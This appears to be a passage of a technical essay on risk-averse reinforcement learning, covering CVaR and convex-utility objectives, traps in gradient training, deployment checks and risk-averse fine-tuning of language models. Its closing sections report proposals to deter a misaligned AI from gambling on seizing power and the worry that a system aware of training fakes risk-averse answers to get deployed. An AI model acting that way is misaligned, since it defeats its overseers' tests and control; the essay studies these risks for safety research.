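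Muni and colleagues return to the running total and address a different weakness. In Bäuerle and Ott's formulation, the whole learning signal comes at the end of the run, when the agent finds out whether it has missed the target. A run with an infinite horizon has no end, so the signal never arrives. The formulation's Bellman equation has the right solution only within a narrow class of unbounded functions. Among bounded functions, its only solution is zero everywhere, so a learner that starts with every estimate at zero would never change them.

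The 2026 method pays the agent at each step for reducing the amount it still needs:

max(b, 0) − max(b − r, 0)

An agent that needs 10 and receives 3 gets a learning reward of 3. If it needs only 2 and receives 3, it gets a learning reward of 2, and after it reaches the target it gets 0. The discounted sum of these learning rewards equals the initial amount needed minus the final shortfall. For a fixed target the initial amount is a constant, so the best policy is the same as before. The value function is now bounded, and each Bellman update shrinks the error by a factor of γ from any bounded starting point.

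Muni and colleagues put b on a grid and prove error bounds that shrink in proportion to the grid spacing. If rewards are at most 1 in absolute value and γ = 0.99, b ranges from −100 to 100, so a spacing of 0.1 replaces each original state with 2,001 states. But one training run covers all levels of caution, because each level corresponds to a different starting target. Godbout and Durand's result concerns policies that track a risk level, so it doesn't conflict with this.

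They use value iteration and Q-learning, which avoids the CVaR gradient rather than repairing it. They point out that most policy gradient methods for static CVaR still search only among policies that depend on the current state alone. Even the best such policy does not in general achieve the best static CVaR.

### One run or the average of many

The distinction between averages and single runs also affects objectives that are concave in λ, which seemed to need no change. The visitation distribution is an average over infinitely many runs, but a deployed agent produces only a limited number. *Challenging Common Assumptions in Convex Reinforcement Learning* (2022) compares the utility of the average visits with the average utility of the visits in actual runs. The two are equal for expected reward, which is linear in the visits, but can differ for nonlinear utilities. The paper proves that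 optimising the utility of the average visits when the designer needs the average utility can cause a significant error.

The robot in the shed shows how large the difference can be. Leaving with probability 1/9 at each step maximises the entropy of its average visits, at 0.693, but the time it leaves varies between runs. A run in which it leaves after one step has an entropy of only 0.325, and the average entropy of a single run is about 0.53. A robot that always leaves after exactly seven steps achieves 0.692 in every run. The usual objective scores the two robots almost equally, although the second explores more evenly within a run, on average.

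The second robot needs to count its steps, which it cannot do with a policy that depends only on its current location. More generally, the entropy of a single run depends on where the agent has already been, so a designer who wants to optimise it has to enlarge the state, as with static CVaR. Whether she should optimise it depends on how she will use the agent. A thousand robots that pool their observations can cover the area together even if each one covers it badly, but if she sends out only one, a policy that is optimal for the average visits may serve her poorly.

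## Do the guarantees survive neural networks, sampling and poor coverage?

For objectives concave in the visitation distribution, the theorem that every stationary point is optimal assumes that the policy has separate probabilities for every state, that the learner knows the exact gradient, and that training runs start in enough different states. Few real learners meet these conditions. A neural network shares its parameters between states, sampled runs give noisy gradients, and a robot usually starts each run from the same spot. Shared parameters can create suboptimal stationary points even for an ordinary reward. Noise and poor coverage don't create new optima, but they can prevent the learner from reaching the existing one in any practical length of training.

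### Policies that cannot tell states apart

Suppose an agent turns left or right at one junction and then again at another. It earns 1 for two left turns, 0.8 for two right turns and nothing otherwise. The junctions look identical to the agent, so it has to use the same probability p of turning left at both. Ignoring discounting, its value is

p² + 0.8(1−p)²

The slope is 3.6p − 1.6, which is negative below p = 4/9. A learner that starts at p = 0.4 therefore ends at p = 0 and earns 0.8, although it could earn 1. The slope is negative near p = 0 because the learner turns left twice with a probability of only p², but fails to turn right twice with a probability of about 2p.

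The proof of the theorem fails at its first step here, as it does in Bhandari and Russo's left–right example, because the set of achievable visitation distributions λ is not convex. The midpoint between the distributions for "always left" and "always right" is that of an agent that turns left twice in half of its runs and right twice in the other half. No single p can produce this behaviour, because the agent has to match its second turn to its first. At p = ½, only a quarter of the runs contain two left turns. The objective does not cause the failure, since the reward is linear in λ. The map from p to λ also has a well-behaved inverse, because p is the share of left turns at the first junction.

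Better coverage does not remove the trap. The slope at p = 0 is still negative if a third of the runs start at the first junction, a third at the second junction after a left turn, and a third at the second junction after a right turn. With the same starting distribution, an agent with a separate probability for each of these three situations would reach the optimum.

The loss can be much larger than 0.2. Suppose a run has ten identical-looking junctions. Turning left at all ten earns 1, turning right at the first ends the run with 0.1, and turning right at any later one ends it with 0. If the learner turns left with probability p at each junction, the value is p¹⁰ + 0.1(1−p). A learner that starts below about p = 0.6 ends at p = 0, where it earns a tenth of what it could.

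A neural network seldom confuses two states this completely, but an update that improves its behaviour in one state also changes it in states with similar inputs. The set of visits it can achieve is therefore generally curved too.

### What newer theorems assume instead

The 2023 paper by Barakat and colleagues allows any policy that applies a softmax to a smooth function of the parameters, which includes many neural networks. Its global guarantee replaces convexity of the whole set with a local condition. For every parameter setting, the local inverse from visits back to parameters must cover the same initial fraction of the straight line towards the best visits. The agent at the identical junctions does not meet this condition.

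The paper calls this condition overparametrisation and leaves open whether practical neural networks satisfy it. Without it, the theory guarantees only that the slope becomes small, and a learner that settles on two right turns meets that standard.

The learner also has to estimate λ from its visits to compute the reward R = ∂F/∂λ. Counting visits works on a small grid but not when most states never occur twice. Barakat and colleagues therefore proposed approximating λ with a weighted sum of chosen features, fitted by regression. If no such sum matches the true λ, an error remains however many samples the learner collects.

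Barakat, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Scalable General Utility Reinforcement Learning*, criticise this regression. Suppose an agent visits a million states equally often, and a fitted model gives half of them twice the correct probability and the other half zero. The average squared error is only 10⁻¹², so the regression barely penalises the mistake, but an entropy objective would assign infinite reward to the states given zero probability. The regression also weights states by how often runs start there, and its bound grows as one over the smallest starting probability. With a million possible starting states, that factor is at least a million.

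Their alternative is maximum likelihood, which picks the model that makes the sampled states most probable. The number of samples it needs for a total error of ε grows as m/ε², where m is the number of parameters in the model of the visits, and does not depend on the number of states. But the constants are large, so with 1,000 parameters and the bound's regularity constants set to 1, guaranteeing a total error of 0.1 with 95 per cent confidence takes about a billion sampled states for a single policy. The guarantee also assumes that the model can represent the true visits exactly and that the learner finds the best fit, which is hard to ensure if the model is a neural network.

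This method makes the visits easier to estimate but does not address the problem of restricted policies. The 2025 paper's global guarantee still requires the overparametrisation condition, and for non-concave utilities the paper shows only that the gradient becomes small.

Milosevic and Scherf start from the form of the update. Common deep learning methods such as proximal policy optimisation improve a linear approximation of the objective while penalising large changes in the policy. They show that such methods perform a version of mirror descent on the set of achievable visits, in which each step maximises

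⟨∇F(λₖ), λ − λₖ⟩ − D(λ, λₖ)/η

Here λₖ is the current visitation distribution, D measures how far the new distribution is from λₖ, and η sets the step size. The update uses only the slope of F at the current policy, so it works the same way for any differentiable F.

How good a learner's final policy is still depends on the shape of F, because a learner maximising a convex F can stop far from the best policy. On a 5-by-5 grid, Milosevic and Scherf maximise a convex measure of how much two policies differ, while keeping both close to an initial policy. They report a close-to-optimal result, but one grid is little evidence of how often such a learner would get stuck.

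### Assumptions about the environment

Lin, Magd and Vaswani (2026), in *Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, avoid the overparametrisation condition by assuming more about the environment. They study processes with a fixed number of steps H, in which the transition probabilities have the form

P(s′|s,a) = φ(s,a)ᵀ M ψ(s′)

The learner is given the feature lists φ and ψ and has to estimate only the matrix M. If two states had the same features for every action, they would lead to the same next states with the same probabilities. The features must therefore distinguish the two junctions in the example above, since a left turn leads to a different place from each.

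At each iteration, the learner estimates M and its own visits, computes R, and estimates the value of each action under R. It adds a bonus for actions whose features it has rarely encountered, so that it explores them. It then multiplies each action's probability by exp(ηQ), where Q is the estimated value, and rescales the probabilities to sum to one. This update is called the natural policy gradient.

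The proof bounds the gap between the best policy and the current one without examining stationary points. By concavity, this gap is at most the ordinary value gap between the two policies under the current R, which the performance difference lemma splits into contributions from each state. In each state, the multiplicative update is a standard method for choosing repeatedly among options whose scores change, and its average shortfall against any fixed choice shrinks as 1/√K over K iterations. Because this holds in every state, the proof needs no assumption about coverage. The exploration bonus controls the errors in the estimated values.

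The result applies to a mixture that draws one of the K policies at random. For constrained problems, Lu and colleagues objected that the policy drawn may be bad even if the mixture is good. This objection is weaker here because no policy can beat the optimum, so good policies cannot offset bad ones in the average. If the average gap to the optimum is ε, at most half of the policies have a gap above 2ε, so an operator could draw one policy and keep it.

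The number of runs is of the order of

H⁸ d(d² + d′)(L + G)⁴ / ε⁴

where d and d′ are the lengths of the two feature lists, G bounds the slope of the utility, and L bounds how fast that slope changes. With ten steps, ten features of each kind, L + G = 2 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives about 2 × 10¹⁶ runs even without its constants and logarithms. For entropy, Lin and colleagues add a small constant τ to each probability to keep the slopes finite, and L is then 1/τ. Taking τ = 0.01 makes L equal to 100, which contributes a factor of about 10⁸ on its own.

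A second version reuses runs from earlier policies and needs only about 1/ε² runs, apart from an error that depends on the policy class. Lin and colleagues also extend this rate to linear decision processes, where the learner knows only the features of the current state and action.

In the table below, ε is the remaining slope for guarantees about stationary points and the suboptimality gap for guarantees about the optimum. The rates omit logarithms and all constants.

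| Result | Main assumptions | What the learner reaches | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barakat and colleagues, 2023, visits fitted by regression | Smooth utility, every state a possible start | Small slope, plus a fitting error | 1/ε⁴ |
| Barakat and colleagues, 2025, visits fitted by likelihood | Smooth utility, model contains the true visits | Small slope | m/ε⁴ |
| The same method with a concave utility | Overparametrisation as well | Near the optimum | m/ε⁴ |
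| Milosevic and Scherf | Differentiable utility | No bound | No bound |
| Lin and colleagues, fresh runs | Smooth concave utility, known features | Mixture near the optimum | 1/ε⁴ |
| Lin and colleagues, reused runs | Conditions on the policy class as well | Mixture near the optimum, plus a projection error | 1/ε² |

The global guarantees in the table all require concavity, so none covers the CVaR of outcomes. They also exclude the most direct form of caution about rewards, the worst score across a set of candidate rewards. That objective is concave, but it has kinks where the worst candidate changes, and the theorems require slopes that change smoothly. Lin and colleagues also require the reward for each state and action to depend on only a few entries of λ, but which candidate is worst depends on all of them. The designer could smooth the kinks, but the reward would still depend on every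 entry.

### Slow progress without a trap

Even a full table with no bad stationary points can take a very long time to train. Suppose an agent must open twenty doors in a row to get a reward and starts by opening each with probability ½. The best policy reaches the last door 524,288 times as often as the learner does, so the coverage ratio there is 524,288. The step bound that Agarwal and colleagues proved for expected reward grows with the square of this ratio, which is about 2.7 × 10¹¹ here.

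Sampling makes matters worse, because only about one run in a million gets through all twenty doors. A learner that collects 1,000 runs per update therefore gets a reward in roughly one update out of a thousand. In all the others, its estimated slope is exactly zero, so the estimate doesn't show whether the learner is at a true stationary point.

Starting the runs at randomly chosen doors solves this problem, since the coverage ratio is then at most 200 for γ = 0.9. But the designer needs a simulator that can start anywhere, or some other way to place the agent behind the doors. In a very large state space, each state gets such a small share of the random starts that the ratio can again be huge.

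The guarantees also require more samples as the horizon lengthens. When the target slope is small, the 2023 sample bound by Barakat and colleagues grows as 1/(1−γ)⁶, and they calculate that the bound for an earlier method grows as 1/(1−γ)²⁵. At γ = 0.9, these factors are 10⁶ and 10²⁵.

Softmax policies also slow learning, because their gradients shrink when the policy rarely takes an action. If a single state has two actions whose values differ by 1, and the better action starts with a probability of one in a million, exact gradient ascent with step size 1 takes about 500,000 steps to raise that probability to ½. The multiplicative update that Lin and colleagues use takes about 14 steps, because it does not scale its changes by the current probability.

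In a chain of states, these delays can compound. Until the learner has improved its behaviour in later states, the right action in an earlier state may look worse than the alternatives, so the learner makes it rarer and then has to recover from a very low probability. *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2021) constructs a decision process with at most three actions per state in which the number of steps grows like the number of states raised to a power that is itself exponential in 1/(1−γ). This result holds for ordinary expected reward with exact slopes, a reasonable starting policy and good coverage. A learner can therefore be guaranteed to reach the optimum eventually and still make no visible progress during any training run of practical length.

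### CVaR gradients from sampled runs

CVaR has its own sampling problem because the usual estimator ranks the sampled runs by return and keeps only the worst fraction α. At α = 0.05, it keeps 50 runs from a batch of 1,000. If returns vary about as much within the tail as outside it, the learner needs about 20,000 runs to estimate the gradient as precisely as a learner that maximises average return does with 1,000.

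Luo and Delage (2026), in *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients*, point out that the discarded runs are also the most successful ones. They call this "blindness to success", a term from *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) by Greenberg and colleagues. If an agent solves its task in 94 per cent of runs, the worst 5 per cent are all failures, so the estimate includes none of its successes. If all those failures have the same return, the estimated slope is zero, which can happen even with exact gradients.

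According to Luo and Delage, Greenberg and colleagues proposed sampling dangerous conditions more often so that more runs are informative. This requires some control over the environment's randomness, which a simulator may offer but the real world usually doesn't. Another remedy mixes a policy trained on average return with an adjustable one, and helps mainly if average return and the cautious objective favour the same action in most states. Return capping replaces any return above a target with the target itself, and rewards the agent at each step for approaching it, much as Muni and colleagues do. Every run then contributes to learning, but the designer has to estimate the right target.

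Luo and Delage's own method uses the fact that CVaR is the average of the quantiles below α:

CVaR at level α = (1/α) ∫₀^α (quantile at level β) dβ

The β-quantile is the return that a fraction β of runs fall below. The learner uses all the runs to train a network that predicts the quantiles of the remaining return from each state. For each run, it draws a level β between 0 and α, then adjusts β during the run according to the rewards received. In the simplest version, an action receives a signal of β if its outcome reaches the predicted quantile and β − 1 if it falls short. At β = 0.1, those signals are +0.1 and −0.9, so good runs also affect learning. The method adds the resulting gradient to the usual CVaR gradient, with a weight that can shrink during training.

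Luo and Delage tested it with neural networks on three tasks where the cautious behaviour is easy to recognise. They used only 20 runs per update and repeated each experiment with ten random seeds.

| Task | Source of risk | α | Runs in the tail | Usual CVaR gradient | With quantile gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | Noise with standard deviation 30 on one square | 0.1 | 2 | No reasonable policy | Quickly settled on the safe path |
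| Lunar lander | Noise with standard deviation 100 for landing on the right | 0.2 | 4 | Slow to reach high returns | Landed on the left nearly always |
| Inverted pendulum | Noise with standard deviation 10 per step on one side | 0.2 | 4 | Cautious but slow | Cautious, with high returns |

In the maze, one visit to the noisy square adds noise that averages zero but has a CVaR of about −53 at level 0.1. The safe path is therefore better unless it is more than 50 steps longer. An agent that wanders until the time limit without touching that square gets the same return every time, which produces the flat tail that Luo and Delage blame for the failure of the usual gradient. Return capping also achieved high returns in the maze, where the correct target could be supplied, but it did not find the safe path with every seed.

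These results show that using more of the data can turn failure into success, but not that the method avoids the traps described earlier. Suppose the agent again chooses between action A, which costs 1 with probability 0.2, and action B, which always costs 0.5, with α = 0.5. If it chooses both equally often, the predicted quantile is a cost of 0.5 for every β between 0.1 and 0.5. Action B always does at least this well, so its average signal is β. Action A does worse a fifth of the time, so its average signal is β − 0.2. (Below β = 0.1, the signals are equal.) The quantile gradient therefore also pushes the learner towards B, although A has the better CVaR. Luo and Delage leave open whether their quantile updates converge to the best policy from an arbitrary start.

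### Would a larger network help?

Networks with far more parameters than they seem to need may escape suboptimal stationary points here, depending on what causes those points. In other areas of machine learning, such networks often train well even though their objectives are not convex.

Extra parameters can remove the trap at the identical-looking junctions, provided the network's input contains something that distinguishes them. If small changes in the parameters can produce every small change in the full table of action probabilities, a stationary point of the network is also a stationary point of the table, and the theorem for tables applies. For each state, this takes at least one fewer parameter than there are actions. A grid with 16 states and 4 actions therefore needs at least 48, which is easy to provide. A robot's camera can produce far more images than any network has parameters,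 so even a very large network can still be a restricted policy class in this sense.

Extra capacity cannot remove the CVaR trap between A and B, because the learner can already represent every policy there, and always choosing B is better than any nearby policy. Small changes in a network's parameters make only small changes in its policy, so any parameters that produce this policy are also a local optimum. (A softmax network can only approach this policy, but the gradient still leads towards it.) Large steps or sampling noise might carry a learner out of the trap, whatever the network's size, but neither is guaranteed to do so.

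Few experiments have tested neural networks on nonlinear objectives, and most cannot show whether the guarantees hold. In the 2025 paper by Barakat and colleagues, agents learned from demonstrations on grid problems with 100, 1,000 and 10,000 states. Counting visits worked fairly well on the smallest problem, but the fitted model did much better on the larger ones. The researchers also tested the fitted model on a navigation task and a StarCraft battle with continuous states. The objective was concave in λ, so these tests could not reveal the suboptimal stationary points that convexity can create. They also compared the fitted model's results with those from counting, not with the best attainable value.

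Luo and Delage's maze is more informative because the best cautious path is known. A network trained with the quantile gradient found that path, while the usual CVaR gradient failed with a neural network too. The learning signal made the difference, rather than extra parameters. Luo and Delage left out Ant and HalfCheetah, two popular simulated robots, because agents could earn high returns while wandering near the starting point, which made it unclear what cautious behaviour would look like. A direct test would train networks of increasing size on small problems where the best CVaR can be computed, and record how often each ends at the wrong policy from different starting points.

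## What this implies for deploying risk-averse agents

Until someone runs such a test, a developer who wants to deploy a risk-averse agent has to judge it without knowing whether training found the best policy. How much that matters depends on what she wants to establish by training the agent.

### Chosen caution and failed optimisation

Suppose the developer trains an agent on CVaR in the earlier choice between action A (a cost of 1 with probability 0.2) and action B (a sure cost of 0.5). The training curve flattens, and the agent chooses B every time. Always choosing B is optimal at level 0.3 but a suboptimal stationary point at level 0.5, and the behaviour and the flat curve look the same in both cases. The needless detour on the Cliffwalk grid without slippery squares could also be mistaken for caution.

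A developer who thinks the agent is too cautious may raise α to make it less so. This won't work, because always choosing B is a local optimum for every α below 1. She may then conclude that the agent is inherently cautious, when it is stuck at that local optimum.

A learner that gets stuck at A at level 0.3 makes the opposite error, which is more dangerous. The developer has used a cautious objective and training has converged, yet the agent is riskier, by the measure it was trained on, than a rule that always picks B.

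A flat training curve is also weaker evidence of convergence at more cautious levels, where α is lower. The bound that Huang and colleagues prove for convergence to a stationary point gets worse as α falls, so an agent that seems to have stopped may still be changing slowly. Caution can also come from training that doesn't target it, so a cautious model is not proof that a cautious objective worked. Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025), in *AI as Decision-Maker*, studied 50 language models and found that tuning for harmlessness, helpfulness and honesty made them more risk-averse.

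### Is an adequate policy enough?

One can reply that deployment only requires an adequate policy. If the developer can tolerate a CVaR of up to 0.6, an agent that scores 0.5 is good enough, even if 0.4 was possible. Measuring the CVaR of a finished policy is also much easier than optimising it, because the developer can run the policy many times and average the worst outcomes without needing a theorem about stationary points.

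This kind of measurement can miss rare failures. If 1,000 runs contain no disaster, the probability of one could still be as high as about 0.3 per cent (at 95 per cent confidence). At level 0.05, a disaster with a loss of 1 could then add about 0.06 to the CVaR without appearing in the tests. The results also apply to deployment only if the test runs resemble it.

Some theoretical guarantees hold for suboptimal policies too. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, consider a designer who has a proxy reward and an existing reference policy. She doesn't know the true reward, but she assumes that it has correlation r with the proxy across the states and actions the reference policy visits. Rescale the proxy so that it has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 over those visits, and measure the true reward in units of its own standard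 deviation. Any policy that keeps to states and actions the reference policy visits then improves on the reference by at least

r E − √(1−r²) √(χ² − E²)

Here E is the policy's average proxy reward, and χ² measures how far its visits to states and actions depart from the reference policy's (the sum of λ²/λ_ref over states and actions, minus 1). The part of the true reward that follows the proxy contributes rE. The designer knows nothing about the rest, so the bound is calculated for the worst case, in which the rest lowers the policy's true reward as much as possible.

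The theorem supports the reply because it doesn't depend on how the designer found the policy. But the bound can be negative, in which case it only limits how much worse the new policy can be than the reference policy. Suppose the reference policy picks each of three actions with equal probability, their proxy rewards are −1.22, 0 and 1.22, and the new policy always picks the last. Then E is 1.22 and χ² is 2. The bound is 0.17 if r is 0.6, zero if r is 0.5, and −0.16 if r is 0.4. The designer has to assume a value for r, because she can't measure it without seeing the true reward.

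With more state-action pairs, the bound can become useless. If the reference policy divides its time equally among a thousand pairs and the new policy spends all its time on one with a proxy reward of 3, the bound at r = 0.6 is about −23.

Liu, Sun and Zheng stress that the visitation estimates matter too. Suppose the reference policy visits some pair once in 10,000 steps and the new policy visits it once in 20. That pair alone adds 25 to χ². If the designer overestimates the reference policy's frequency by a factor of ten, she adds only 2.5, and her bound is too high. Even a correct bound applies only to the average true reward, so it doesn't protect against bad runs.

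If the bound is negative at the end of training, the learner has not maximised it, because the reference policy has a bound of exactly zero. The bound is the minimum of many functions linear in λ, so it is concave in λ, and a tabular learner should be able to maximise it. A negative final value therefore means that something went wrong in training.

The reply is right that a developer can accept or reject a policy without knowing the best one, but once she has rejected a policy, she needs to know why it scored poorly. The task may allow nothing better, in which case she shouldn't deploy at all, or training may have got stuck, in which case she should train again. She can tell these cases apart only by estimating the suboptimality gap.

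### Checks a developer can run

The easiest check is to score two other policies on the same risk measure: one trained on average cost, and a trivial safe one, such as always refusing or always taking the sure cost. She can also train from several starting policies, or start at α = 1 and lower α gradually. The table shows these checks applied to the choice between A and B, for a learner stuck in each kind of trap. As before, θ is the probability of choosing A.

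| Check | α = 0.5, learner stuck at B (CVaR 0.5) | α = 0.3, learner stuck at A (CVaR 0.67) |
|---|---|---|
| Score the risk-neutral policy (A) | 0.4, which exposes the trap | 0.67, the same policy |
| Score the trivial safe policy (B) | 0.5, the same policy | 0.5, which exposes the trap |
| Ten starts with θ drawn at random | At least one ends at A, with 99% probability | At least one ends at B, almost certainly |
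| Lower α gradually from 1 | Ends at A, the better action | Ends at A, the worse action |

The developer needs to compare the agent with both the risk-neutral policy and refusal, since each comparison exposes only one of the traps. Together they can still miss a third. Suppose the CVaR level is 0.5 and we replace action A with three options: refusing the task at a cost of 0.9, a gamble that costs 1 with probability 0.3 and nothing otherwise, and a mild gamble that costs 0.6 with probability 0.2 and 0.3 otherwise. The risk-neutral policy takes the first gamble, which has a CVaR of 0.6. A learner stuck at the sure cost of 0.5 does better than both that policy and refusal, but the mild gamble is better still, with a CVaR of 0.42.

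Comparing models at a single CVaR level can also mislead a developer who is unsure which level she cares about. *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models* (Nitsure, Mroueh and colleagues, 2023) gives a statistical significance test for whether one model's scores second-order dominate another's, meaning that its CVaR is at least as good at every level. The test compares only models that have already been trained, so it can't reveal whether a better one could be.

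Training from different starting points reveals a trap when the runs end at different policies, but runs that end at the same policy are only weak evidence that there is no trap, particularly if the good starting region is small. For example, suppose one alternative loses 0.51 once in a hundred times and otherwise loses nothing. At level 0.1, a learner has to start above θ = 0.91 to find it, and ten random starts would all miss it 39 per cent of the time. The starting policies must also behave differently from one another. Developers often repeat training with new random seeds, but if every run begins from the same pretrained network, the seeds change only the noise. In the A and B example at level 0.5, a hundred runs with different seeds would all end at B if they started at θ = ½ with small steps and accurate gradients.

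At level 0.3, however slowly she lowers α, the schedule fails for the same reason as a sudden switch from average cost to CVaR. It helps to run a second schedule that starts from B at a low level and raises α, because the learner then stays at B all the way up to 1. The two schedules give different policies at both 0.5 and 0.3, and keeping the one with the lower CVaR gives the right answer each time. As with multiple starts, this works only if one of the schedules passes near the best policy.

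None of these checks bounds the gap. To bound it, the developer can build a small model of the task with known transition probabilities and optimise over the visitation distribution λ directly. In *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) train against the worst utility function in a set. For policy gradients, they guarantee only a stationary point, but in a small tabular model, where they can optimise over λ, they get a global guarantee.

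If the objective is concave in λ, there is a cheaper certificate. Freeze the reward R = ∂F/∂λ at the learned policy and find the best policy for that fixed reward, which is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. By concavity, the improvement under R is at least as large as the suboptimality gap. Take the robot that maximises the entropy of its time in the shed and the garden, and suppose it has learned to leave with probability 0.1 at each step. Its frozen reward is 0.64 in the shed and 0.75 in the garden. The best policy for that reward leaves at once and averages 0.737, against 0.692 for the learned policy, so the gap is at most 0.045. (It is really about 0.001.)

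For the CVaR of total cost, the developer can again add the running total to the state, then solve a linear programme for each cut-off on a grid. At level 0.05, a grid with a spacing of 0.01 misses the true optimum by at most 0.095, because the objective can change up to 19 times as fast as the cut-off. The certificate covers only the small model. If that model leaves out the states where the real agent performs badly, a gap of zero in the model does not establish that the real agent is close to optimal.

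Agents trained against an adversary need one more check, because the adversary may have searched badly and made the agent's worst-case score look better than it is. Liu, Wu and colleagues note that when the adversary's problem isn't concave, the usual alternating updates to agent and adversary can cycle instead of settling. The developer should freeze the final policy and attack it with new adversaries from fresh starting points, to find weaknesses the training adversary missed. A policy can still be poor even if it survives every attack. The robot stuck at the junction would pass because it scores 0.6 in both of its possible worlds, although it could have scored 0.667.

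### Risk-averse fine-tuning of language models

Developers usually fine-tune a language model to maximise its average score from a reward model, a second network that predicts which answers people prefer. A penalty keeps the model close to its original behaviour. *Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) replaced the average with CVaR, updating the model on its lowest-scoring responses. Its experiments used three training seeds and extended to GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters.

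In *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) train a single model that takes α as an input, so users can choose the level of caution after training. They used Pythia-70M for their main results and also tested Pythia-2.8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The tasks were to avoid harmful answers, avoid toxic text and write positive film reviews.

Their convergence theorem guarantees only convergence to a stationary point. A second theorem shows that good performance at the training levels extends to every level between them, but it assumes that the policy is already near the optimum at the training levels, which the convergence theorem does not guarantee. The method also learns the CVaR cut-off and the policy together by gradient steps, and in the choice between A and B this can converge to the original trap.

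No experiment in the main results tests for suboptimal stationary points, but some of the numbers bear on the question. For comparison, the researchers trained separate models with the earlier method, each at one fixed level, and scored them at other levels. These are the scores for avoiding harm, where higher is better:

| Training level | Score at α = 0.2 | Score at α = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8.48 | 9.14 |
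| 0.3 | 7.01 | 9.12 |
| 0.5 | 5.75 | 9.10 |
| 0.7 | 5.47 | 9.16 |
| 0.9 | 5.57 | 8.74 |
| One model that takes α as input | 8.54 | 9.19 |

In the left column, training at a cautious level greatly improves the worst fifth of responses, so the objective changes behaviour in the intended direction.

The right column shows an odder result. At level 0.8, the model trained at 0.9 does worse than every model trained at a more cautious level, by about twice the standard deviation across seeds. It could still be the best model at level 0.9, but only if its responses between the 80th and 90th percentiles scored about three points higher than the other models'. That would be surprising, so the result suggests that training at 0.9 stopped short of the best policy. It doesn't prove this, because the scores leave out the penalty for departing from the original model.

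The researchers also ran their gradient method separately at each fixed level, and it beat the earlier method in most cases. So the earlier method often performed worse than it could have, either because it got stuck at a suboptimal stationary point or because its updates waste data.

These experiments are not an adequate test for suboptimal stationary points. Each result averages five seeds, but all five start from the same pretrained model, so the runs don't have meaningfully different starting points. The main comparisons also lack a baseline that always gives the same polite refusal, which might score well on harm and toxicity. If it did, a good CVaR on those tasks would be little evidence that the model had learned anything subtle.

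### Proposals for risk-averse AI systems

In *Risk-Averse AIs*, Thornley and MacAskill (2026) argue that AI companies should train advanced systems to be risk-averse about resources such as money and computing power. They worry that a misaligned system, one with goals its developers didn't intend, might gamble on seizing power. If each extra dollar is worth less to the system than the last, it may prefer a modest, fairly certain payment to a risky rebellion.

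They recommend constant absolute risk aversion, in which the utility of wealth w might be

u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w)

with w in dollars. Suppose the system thinks that a rebellion has a 50 per cent chance of success, and that people have a 51 per cent chance of keeping a promise to pay. Even unlimited wealth has a utility of only 1, so a promise of about $394 is enough to make cooperation the better option.

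Too much risk aversion can make an agent unsafe as well as unhelpful. Thornley and MacAskill point out that an overly risk-averse system would rather steal for a 99 per cent chance of $10 than cooperate for a 51 per cent chance of $394. The system cooperates with the coefficient of 0.01 used above, but it would steal if the coefficient were 0.1, because stealing would have an expected utility of 0.63 and cooperating 0.51.

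This form of caution is equivalent to the entropic risk measure, so it avoids the suboptimal stationary points that CVaR can have. In a multi-step process, the state has to include the agent's wealth, and the usual conditions on coverage and tabular policies still apply.

One of the training methods Thornley and MacAskill propose goes further by making the cautious objective coincide with ordinary reward. They would pay the system so that its expected utility rises linearly with its expected return. For returns G between 0 and 0.9, for example, a payment of −100 ln(1−G) dollars has a utility of exactly G. The system would get $69 for a return of 0.5 and $230 for 0.9. Maximising expected utility would then be the same as maximising expected return, so the method would create no new optimisation problem.

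A learner rewarded with utility has almost no gradient to follow when it chooses between large sums, because a prize of $2,000 and a prize of $1 million differ in utility by about two parts in a billion. The bigger difficulty is that nobody can train a system on real opportunities to take over the world, so its risk aversion has to carry over from small gambles to enormous ones.

Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, tested this by training models on hypothetical gambles with prizes of up to $100 and then offering them astronomically large prizes. Qwen3-8B chose the cautious option in about 2 per cent of the astronomical cases before training and about 70 per cent after supervised training on worked answers. Training on pairs of better and worse answers gave 52 per cent, and adding a risk-aversion signal to the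 network's internal activity gave 39 per cent. Even the best versions took the risky option about a third of the time, which is far too often for a safeguard against rebellion.

In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) instead described a risk-averse character in a short document. They gave the document to a frozen copy of the model and trained a second copy to respond the same way without it. They did this with 12 versions of the document and four Qwen and Gemma models of 9 to 31 billion parameters, using 960 open-ended prompts, none in the format of the test questions.

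On variations of the test format, such as acting through a tool or dividing a budget freely, the best Qwen students chose correctly in 90 and 95 per cent of cases, compared with 46 to 57 per cent for models trained on the original format. With Gemma, the models trained on the original format did as well as the students or better.

The largest Gemma student also overshot, choosing too cautiously on every item near the target utility's indifference point. Measuring only how often it avoided long shots would have made the training look successful. Training also had the unintended effect of making all four models more inclined to prefer immediate rewards.

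A plateau in a learning curve doesn't necessarily mean that training has converged. The Gemma models hardly changed for the first couple of million training tokens and then improved sharply, so a developer who had stopped early would have concluded that the method failed. The Qwen models improved early, but on the standard questions they levelled off well below what the same models achieved when given the document, so they were capable of better behaviour. Dhoot and colleagues don't establish whether the trained models had reached a stationary point, had too few trainable parameters to improve further, or needed more training.

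None of these experiments tests for suboptimal stationary points. The supervised methods used by Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues learn from answers that a formula has marked as correct, so they don't search for a cautious policy by trial and error. The methods' failures look more like failures to generalise. A developer could use the same formula to compute the best possible score on the training gambles and measure how far a model falls short of it. This would distinguish failed optimisation from failed generalisation.

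An agent could score perfectly on every check described above without being risk-averse. Thornley and MacAskill warn that a system which already values vast resources and understands that it is in training may give risk-averse answers to get deployed. The checks measure only behaviour in tests, where such a system would behave exactly like one that is really risk-averse.
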